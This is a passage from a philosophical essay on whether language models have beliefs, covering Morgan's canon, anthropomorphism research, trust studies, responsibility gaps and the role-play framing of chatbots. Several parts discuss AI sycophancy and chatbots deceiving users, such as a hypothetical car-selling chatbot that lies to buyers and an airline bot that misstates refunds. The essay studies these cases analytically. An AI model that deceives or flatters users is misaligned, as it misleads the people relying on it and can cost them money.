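These tests are hard to design. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers have to write new questions to be sure the model has not seen them. If they only change the girl's name, the model may still be repeating an answer it has learned. If they change everything, a failure might have some other cause. Grzankowski and colleagues think the deflationist has to explain how new a question must be. An inflationist who cites the model's successes has to explain this too.

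Other deflationists argue that a model's history rules out mental states. Bender and her co-authors wrote that a language model's text cannot rest on any model of the reader's state of mind, partly because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model may well learn something about its readers when developers reward it for replies that people prefer. They also object that such arguments assume that a mind requires a certain history or a body, which is usually in dispute, and they call the prospects for these arguments "bleak".

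That last judgement seems too harsh. There can be good reasons for a disputed premise, and Davidson and Millikan both argued at length for a condition of this kind. But Grzankowski and colleagues do show that anyone who relies on such a premise has to defend it rather than treat it as a plain fact about how language models work.

### Morgan's canon

The idea that we should prefer the simpler explanation by default has a famous source in the study of animals. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a dog that could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan knew that the dog had first lifted the latch by accident and then gradually learned to repeat what had worked, but a visitor might have concluded that it understood latches. In 1894 he proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that we should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if we can explain it by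 a lower one.

Researchers have interpreted this rule in several ways. The first two columns of the table follow Fitzpatrick, and the third applies each version to a chatbot whose behaviour we can explain with or without attributing beliefs to it.

| Version | Instruction | Verdict on the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibitive | Never explain animal behaviour by mental states | It has no beliefs, whatever it does |
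| Conservative | Accept the lower explanation whenever it fits the evidence | It has no beliefs, as far as we know |
| Restraining | Do not accept the higher explanation while a lower one fits | None yet |
| Cautionary | Remember how often researchers have been too quick to accept the higher one | None |

The prohibitive version begs the question, as we have seen, and the restraining and cautionary versions do not imply that the chatbot lacks beliefs. A traditionalist who wants to deny it beliefs by default therefore needs the conservative version. Morgan may also have intended this version. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he meant that we should deny the higher faculty in such cases, not merely withhold judgment. Fitzpatrick thinks Morgan wavered between the two.

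People usually defend the conservative version by saying that lower explanations are simpler. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, objected in 2005 that there is more than one kind of simplicity. If chimpanzees and humans solve a problem in the same way, crediting the chimpanzee with a less sophisticated ability is simpler in one respect. But then evolution must have produced two different abilities for the same behaviour. An explanation on which both species inherited one sophisticated ability from a common ancestor would be simpler in that respect. Morgan himself warned that simplicity does not guarantee truth, and noted that the simplest way to explain an animal's behaviour is often to explain it as we would a person's.

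Different kinds of simplicity can also conflict in explanations of a neural network. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found that the model had developed an internal representation of the board, and when they altered this representation, the model's moves changed accordingly. The alternative explanation, that the model succeeded through habits about which moves tend to follow which, credits the model with less but requires a huge number of habits.

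Sober's argument about common ancestors, however, does not support ascribing beliefs to chatbots. Chimpanzees resemble us partly because we are related to them, whereas chatbots write like us because developers trained them on our writing. Similarly, a forged signature may match the original perfectly because the forger meant it to, so the match tells us little about who wrote it.

Another defence of the canon is that people tend to overestimate animals, and a strict rule corrects this bias. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people watching. Fitzpatrick replies that we can guard against this error by withholding judgement until the evidence favours one explanation. A rule that makes us accept the lower explanation goes further, and increases the risk of underestimating animals. Fitzpatrick calls it "armchair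 denialism" to accept a lower explanation merely because someone has thought of one. A critic does something similar if they hear that a chatbot has solved a new problem and conclude, without checking, that it must have seen the answer in training.

Morgan's own argument for the canon was different. Philosophers have generally thought it fatally flawed, but Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) disagree in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*. Morgan assumed that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If a lower faculty is enough for everything an animal does, a higher one would bring no advantage, so we should not expect the animal to have it. Clatterbuck and Sober aim to explain this reasoning, not to defend the canon itself.

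Even if the reasoning is good for animals, it does not transfer easily to chatbots. An animal's abilities build on one another over its evolutionary history. A chatbot can explain a geometry proof but has never had to find its way home, so we cannot assume that it acquired simpler abilities before more sophisticated ones. Training favours whatever improves a model's predictions, somewhat as evolution favours whatever brings an advantage, but the Othello model shows that the more sophisticated method may be the one that improves predictions.

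A more modest use of the canon does apply to language models. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that if we already know a species learns by trial and error, it is reasonable to rule out that explanation before crediting the species with insight. We know that language models sometimes rely on superficial cues, as BERT did, so researchers should rule out such cues before concluding that a model believes something. The canon can help them choose which experiment to do first, but it doesn't help them decide what to conclude if nobody has done it.

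Some researchers state the default in statistical terms, calling the absence of a sophisticated ability the "null hypothesis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* explains why this is misleading, using the example of crows that drop nuts on roads. Researchers testing whether approaching cars affect how many nuts the crows drop start from the hypothesis that cars have no effect. They are entitled to keep that hypothesis until the data count against it, because they can calculate how much the number of dropped nuts would vary for other reasons. No comparable calculation exists for "chatbots have no beliefs". Andrews and Huss, whom the encyclopedia quotes, conclude in the case of animals that the sceptic must explain why the sceptical hypothesis should be the null.

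### The opposite error, and the idealised human

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the term *anthropodenial* for the opposite of anthropomorphism, the refusal to see humanlike traits in other animals that have them. Others call this error "anthropectomy". De Waal thought anthropodenial was especially likely to be a mistake with apes, because they are so closely related to us. Chatbots are not related to us, so the accusation is weaker when used to defend machine belief. It can also beg the question, as the charge of anthropomorphism can, because it assumes that the machine has the belief we are accused of denying.

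*Anthropodenial* is still a useful word, because it reminds us that we can be wrong to deny human traits as well as to ascribe them. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* argues that the study of animal minds makes the most progress when some researchers lean towards ascribing human traits and others lean towards denying them, so each researcher may as well follow their own hunch. This seems sensible for researchers who will test one another's claims, but it is less useful to someone who has to decide now whether to believe what a chatbot says about itself.

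Cameron Buckner adds that people who deny animals a humanlike ability often have an inflated picture of humans. He calls this *anthropofabulation*. For instance, a critic may decide that an ape does not really understand what others see because it relies on cues such as the direction of their gaze, forgetting that people rely on the same cues. People make the same kind of comparison whenever they take a single odd mistake as proof that a language model has no mental states.

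Some such arguments are reasonable. In an example from Grzankowski and colleagues, a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should suspect that the student has memorised the answers. But a failure shows that an ability is missing only if nothing else explains it equally well. Many LLMs have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without seeing the letters directly. That would make its mistake more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

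Another example is an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, his injured son is taken to hospital, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, LLMs were still giving this answer to altered versions in which the *mother* died in the crash or the surgeon was explicitly a man. One commentator concluded that AI was capable only of "pure regurgitation". But if you ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although they know it was Noah. They answer a familiar question without noticing that it has changed, and nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs about the Bible.

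Grzankowski and colleagues rightly offer this only as a suggestive parallel, since people are less easily caught by the altered riddle than the models were, and two systems can make similar mistakes for different reasons. But the comparison does show that if a critic says a real believer would have noticed the change, or would have given up a false claim when the evidence went against it, a fair test would check how often people do these things. A traditionalist may reply that people count as believers because they usually get things right, despite their lapses. That is a better argument, and researchers can test it by looking at how a model does over many ordinary questions.

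### Two defaults

Since the two sides start from different defaults, they can reach different verdicts on similar evidence. Freire and colleagues conclude that there is "no strong evidence" that LLMs and other AI systems genuinely have the intentionality or the kinds of agency that people ascribe to them. They consider several arguments to the contrary. One philosopher argues that LLMs have communicative intentions in a weak sense, because they choose among many possible outputs. Freire and colleagues think this may not be enough if LLMs have no goals of their own and take no part in a shared activity. Another philosopher applies Millikan's theory and concludes that the words LLMs produce are about things in the world. Freire and colleagues reply that this would not show that the model has any mental states, since its words could be about something without the model meaning anything by them.

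They also set aside the success of the intentional stance, which they consider a useful strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like. An interpretationist would object that the successful predictions are the evidence that a system has beliefs. The overview's conclusion therefore depends partly on a theory of belief that its opponents reject. The conclusion is also only that strong evidence is lacking, which is a reason to hold back from attributing beliefs to AI systems but does not establish the traditionalist's claim that they have none.

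Grzankowski and colleagues argue that if you had written to a pen-pal all your life, you would not need to see them to conclude that they had a mind. It would be arbitrary, they say, to withdraw that conclusion merely because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine. They recommend "modest inflationism", on which we may ascribe undemanding mental states to LLMs unless something counts against it. They count belief and desire as undemanding, and advise much more caution about consciousness.

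In this argument, people's habit of ascribing beliefs to LLMs serves mainly as evidence about what the word "belief" covers, so the argument relies less than it may seem to on the impression that the debunker has discredited. People's use of "plant" similarly led botanists to a group that includes all green plants but not kelp, which many people would call a plant. Perhaps "belief" also picks out something that humans and LLMs share. This would be more convincing if we knew how many people mean what they say about chatbots. If most of them are speaking ironically, their usage is no better evidence about the meaning of "belief" than talk of angry seas is about the meaning of "angry".

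The team also faces the objection that undemanding accounts of belief may be false. They answer that such an account can still describe something real. Even if human belief involves more than Fodor's representationalist account mentions, such as self-awareness or feeling, a system with the inner states he described would have what they call "F-beliefs", which they regard as genuine, though sparse, mental states. A traditionalist can accept that F-beliefs exist and decline to call them beliefs. But whether a given model has them depends on what is inside it, and neither that choice of words nor the inflationist's default settles the matter.

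## Whether talk of AI beliefs does harm

Even people who can't decide whether ChatGPT has beliefs have to decide how to talk about it. Knowing whether it has beliefs wouldn't settle the matter, because whether a description helps or misleads people doesn't depend only on whether it is true. Suppose ChatGPT really does believe, wrongly, that you wrote the paper. A colleague who hears this may correct it once and assume that it will remember, as a person would. If ChatGPT stores nothing between conversations, the colleague has been misled by a true report. "My phone thinks we're in the car park" is almost certainly false, but a driver who hears it understands at once why the directions make no sense. To find out whether belief talk does harm, we have to look at what people expect and do when they use it.

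### What the word can hide

In "Talking About Large Language Models", Shanahan warns that words like "believes" and "thinks" hide how a system works and encourage people to see it as more human than it is. He doesn't object to harmless shorthand, such as saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, since nobody then tells the watch to get it right next time. The line between shorthand and literal description is less clear with language models, because instructions suited to a person can work on them. Researchers found in 2022 that they could improve a model's answers to reasoning problems just by telling it to "think step by step". If treating a machine as a person sometimes works, it is harder to notice when it will stop working. Someone who hears that a chatbot "knows" contract law may expect it to say when a question is beyond it, as a good solicitor would.

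Shanahan addresses the warning mainly to people who work on AI, since they also talk to journalists and policy makers. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often researchers write about their systems as if they were people. They used a score called AnthroScore, which Cheng had developed with other colleagues. A program hides the words for the technology in a sentence, such as "the language model", and an older language model called RoBERTa estimates which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

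A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)].

If RoBERTa gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 6% and "it" a probability of 3%, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. A score above zero means the sentence reads more as if it were about a person than a thing. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if it had at least one such sentence.

| Abstracts | Period | Anthropomorphic at the start | At the end |
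| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 158,847 computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv that mention a "system", "network" or "model" | January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| Papers on arXiv about LLMs | Same | Just over 40% | 48% |
| 41,836 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology | 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |

In the ACL Anthology, the rates were highest for papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems, and lowest in older fields such as syntax and semantics.

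These figures cover all language that suits a person, and "believes" is only a small part of it. Some of the increase may also come from changes in the systems. In 2007, researchers had little reason to write that a sentence parser refused or explained anything. The score also doesn't measure whether any reader was misled.

Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned about the assumptions behind the words, and discuss five. One is that methods that suit people are also best for models. People often solve hard problems by talking them through, and models do better on many problems when they write out their reasoning. But a network may not need to reason in English. In one alternative, the program feeds the model's last list of numbers straight back in as the next input, instead of turning it into a word at each step. Ibrahim and Cheng also cite a finding that examples made of random tokens can help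 a model as much as written-out reasoning does. A drawback of feeding the numbers back in is that people can't read them as they can read reasoning in English.

Another assumption is that when a model's behaviour looks human, we should judge it as we would a person's and look for an intention behind it. Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for models' tendency to agree with users and flatter them. The word suggests a weak character, so the obvious remedy is to strengthen that character, for instance with prompts about independence. Ibrahim and Cheng recommend studying the tendency without judging it. Other researchers have used it to help users clarify their ideas, by having a model mirror what they say. When a model appears to deceive, Ibrahim and Cheng suggest examining the training data and how post-training changed the model's outputs, without assuming that the model intends to deceive.

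This is sensible advice, but it does not show that anthropomorphic language caused researchers to overlook the alternatives. To show that, Ibrahim and Cheng would need to compare researchers who write this way with researchers who don't. They also accept that comparisons with people have been productive, and count written-out reasoning among the successes. They recommend using both ways of thinking, which supports supplementing belief talk rather than giving it up.

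### Whether people trust the machine too much

Outside research, the usual worry is that people will rely too much on a machine if they think it has a mind. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) applies this worry to students. In one set of tests, between 11% and 43% of the references GPT-4 supplied did not exist. A student who thinks of the chatbot as a tutor who has read the books may not check its references.

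Much of the evidence that Reinecke and colleagues cite concerns machines other than chatbots. For example, people trust a self-driving car more if it has a name and a voice, although neither affects how it drives. Reinecke and colleagues expect the same with chatbots, and mention an early study that suggests this. But they also describe a benefit in education, where students remember more from teaching materials with some human features, such as a drawing of blood platelets with arms and legs. Nobody yet knows whether a humanlike chatbot helps students in the same way.

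In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested how people respond to advice they think comes from an LLM. In the summer of 2024, 410 American adults each answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw what they were told was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken an earlier test. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers.

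Participants rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 for consciousness and for twenty other mental capacities, either before or after this task. The twenty ratings fell into two groups, which the researchers call intelligence and experience. Intelligence included knowing, memory and reasoning, and averaged 59, while experience included happiness, fear and guilt, and averaged 12.

When the advice conflicted with their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, but those who rated it higher for experience switched somewhat less often. Ratings of consciousness had a weak negative correlation with taking advice (−0.10). The data were about fifty times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. This counts against the warning that people who think a chatbot is conscious will defer to it.

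Participants who ascribed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow it more. A survey that measured only trust would therefore have seemed to confirm the warning.

The study is less reassuring about *belief*. It included no question about believing, but knowing, the closest capacity it covered, was in the group of capacities associated with taking more advice. People who say ChatGPT knows or believes things may therefore rely on it more, even if people who think it is conscious do not.

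But people can rely on advice more without relying on it too much. Participants' accuracy hardly changed when they could switch answers, rising from 62.7% to 63.1%, because the advice was no better than their own judgement. If it had come from a system that was nearly always right about populations, the most trusting participants would have gained the most. It would be more worrying if people trusted advice regardless of its accuracy, and the study found some signs of this. Participants who received better advice were no more willing to take it, and they did not become more cautious in the second half of the task. However, the task was short, and Colombatto and colleagues did not design it to measure learning.

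The results also don't show whether ascribing intelligence to ChatGPT makes people take its advice, or whether people who already find it reliable call it intelligent. The researchers did not vary how they described ChatGPT's mind, so we can't tell whether avoiding the word "believes" would have changed what anyone did. The results might also be different for advice about a relationship or a medical worry than for advice about Colombia.

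### What we would lose without it

In the 2024 note, Shanahan gives a mechanical version of the remark that ChatGPT thinks you wrote a paper, namely that its weights predispose it to emit one string when prompted with another. This version is longer than the original but tells us less, because it covers only a single prompt. We can infer from the original that the mistake may reappear when someone asks ChatGPT for a summary of your work, a list of experts in your field or a suitable referee. To list all such prompts, we would need to know what they have in common, and the easiest way to describe that is to say that ChatGPT treats you as the author.

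Instead of saying that ChatGPT believes you wrote the paper, a cautious speaker could say that it answers *as if* you did. This wording is nearly as short, doesn't imply that ChatGPT believes it, and is often good enough for everyday purposes.

Saying that a system answered "as if" something were true is less helpful when we need to know why it said something false. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer that a refundable ticket is non-refundable. If the chatbot relied on an out-of-date list of fares, the airline should update the list. If the list was correct and the chatbot gave the wrong answer because refunds cost the airline money, updating the list will not help. In both cases the chatbot answered as if the ticket were non-refundable. To tell the cases apart, we have to find out what the system took to be true, which is how the MASK benchmark separates lies from errors.

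In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin expects similar questions to arise in law, where someone may have to decide whether a chatbot deceived or manipulated a user. Shevlin thinks such labels are appropriate if they track patterns that hold across situations, but not if they rest on a single odd reply. A critic could often avoid the word "belief" by asking what the system *represented* as true, but would then be using "represented" to explain the system's behaviour in much the way that other people use "believed".

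### The responsibility gap

Another reason some philosophers want a notion of machine representation is their worry that without it, nobody may be responsible for some of the things machines do. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. If you burn down your house while using a candle in the normal way, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because you had no reason to expect it.

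A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may fit neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer can say the lift had changed its own settings in ways nobody could predict. A robot dog might learn to gallop to save its battery and then run into a child. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.

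Cibralic and Mattingly, whose view Vogt classes as moderate ascriptionism, suggest that the machine itself could be responsible. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Nothing can act, or be responsible for what it does, unless it can represent things.
2. Representing something requires very little. A thermostat does it by being disposed to act whenever its thermometer leaves a certain range.
3. So AI systems can represent things, and we can ascribe actions to them.
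4. So they can be responsible for particular outputs, while the people who build them are responsible for the overall design.

Vogt doubts the last step, since an AI system may merely cause an output, with nobody responsible for it. This would not be so unusual, as one of Matthias's own examples shows. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and during a sandstorm the vehicle falls into a hole and is lost. We don't blame the technician or look for someone else to blame. Society shares the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance.

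The thermostat makes the last step even harder to accept, because nobody would hold a thermostat responsible for a cold house. If it nonetheless represents the temperature, responsibility must require more than representation. Cibralic and Mattingly distinguish *finding* something responsible from *holding* it responsible, and could say that the thermostat is responsible only in the first sense. But then calling it responsible seems to add little to saying that it caused the cold, which is Vogt's point.

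The gap may also be smaller than it looks. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* an adaptive lift without properly warning people of the dangers, even if it could not have predicted the half-hour wait. A company that releases a chatbot is in a similar position. Timaite and Castelle (2025) point out in *Agents Without Agency* that companies may have an incentive to convince the public that their models are "agentic", since this can shift blame from the company to an opaque network.

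Talk of belief could have the same effect. Someone who says "The chatbot thought the ticket was non-refundable" leaves out the airline that deployed the chatbot. But ascribing a belief to something does not in itself excuse anyone. We can say that a guard dog attacked the postman because it thought he was a burglar, and still expect its owner to pay for the damage.

### The beliefs of a character

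In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) agree that avoiding words like "knows" and "thinks" often makes for clumsy prose, but they worry that people who take the words literally will exaggerate how much chatbots resemble us. As a compromise, they recommend saying that the chatbot plays a character and ascribing the beliefs to the character. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) interprets this as putting the ascription inside a "fiction operator", an unspoken phrase such as "in the story". For example, "In the story, Hamlet suspects his uncle" is true even though there is no such prince.

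Suppose that a model's training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and that it has no way to look anything up. It says that France are the world champions. Shanahan and colleagues would say that it is playing a helpful, knowledgeable person from before that final, who sincerely believes this. The same approach lets them distinguish three kinds of falsehood by how the chatbot behaves:

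| Kind of falsehood | Description in terms of role-play | How to recognise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making something up | The chatbot has no settled answer to give in character | The answers vary widely if we generate the reply again and again |
| Honest error | It plays someone truthful, using wrong information | The answers stay much the same |
| Deception | It plays a deceiver | The answers may stay the same in one conversation but change with what the listener knows |

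For the third kind, they imagine a chatbot prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The chatbot has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. An investigator can expose it by playing both buyers in separate conversations and comparing the answers.

Describing a chatbot as playing a role is useful because it gives us much of what we wanted from talk of beliefs without implying that the model itself believes anything. But as Shanahan and colleagues stress, it doesn't make the chatbot's falsehoods less harmful. If a chatbot tricks someone into sending money to a real bank account, that person still loses the money, even if the chatbot was only playing a role.

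Shanahan and colleagues also warn against picturing a chatbot as an actor who has studied a part. A chatbot playing twenty questions may say that it has thought of an object without having settled on one. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, it may name a different object, unless it recorded its choice in a hidden note. Shanahan and colleagues therefore describe the model as a simulator that keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. They say it is unclear how well this description fits models after reinforcement learning, which developers of commercial chatbots use extensively.

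Shevlin raises two objections to treating chatbots as mere role-players. The first is that users will find it hard to stay detached, especially from companion chatbots, which are designed to trigger the social reactions that users must keep suppressing. Even ordinary assistants can trigger such reactions. The television producer Rob Burley described an intense friendship with "Tom", an instance of Claude that claimed to be sentient.

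One reply is that the proposal may still suit researchers and journalists, who can read a transcript without taking part in the conversation. Another is that the product's design is at fault. Freire and colleagues distinguish how humanlike a system's design is from how people interpret it. Changing the design may work better than asking users to choose their words carefully. Shevlin suggests designing models not to claim mental states they plausibly lack. Such a chatbot might say that it believes something, but not that it feels lonely.

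People may also be able to talk about a chatbot's beliefs while staying detached from it. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, a systematic review found that users consistently ascribe beliefs and goals to systems they acknowledge have none. But the trust experiment showed that what people say about a machine can differ from how they act on its advice, so this acknowledgement is weak evidence that they will stay detached.

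Shevlin's second objection is that role-play normally requires a player with a mind, whose beliefs and intentions explain why our predictions about the character succeed.

Shanahan and colleagues can answer that a simulator need not share the properties of what it simulates. A computer can simulate a storm without getting wet, and its forecasts succeed because its equations match how the atmosphere behaves. Similarly, a model may have learned from text how helpful, knowledgeable people talk. This is a good explanation of the chatbot that says France are the champions. It is less satisfying if the chatbot then searches the web, finds that Argentina won, and corrects an article it is writing, because something in the system has to keep track of what the character has found out.

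A simulator can keep track of a character's beliefs without sharing them. In Keeling and Street's Dungeons & Dragons example, Roberta keeps track of what the Ruthless Queen thinks without agreeing with her, and both players revise their picture of the Queen when she does something surprising. But Roberta can do this only because she has beliefs *about* the Queen. If the simulator resembles Roberta, it has some beliefs of its own, and if it doesn't, the comparison with role-play fails to explain how it simulates characters successfully. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the simulator has any beliefs, and take no position on whether it represents its characters internally. Someone can adopt their way of speaking and say that the assistant character thinks you wrote the paper without taking a position on whether the simulator has beliefs, but can't stay neutral while saying that the chatbot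 is *only* playing a role.
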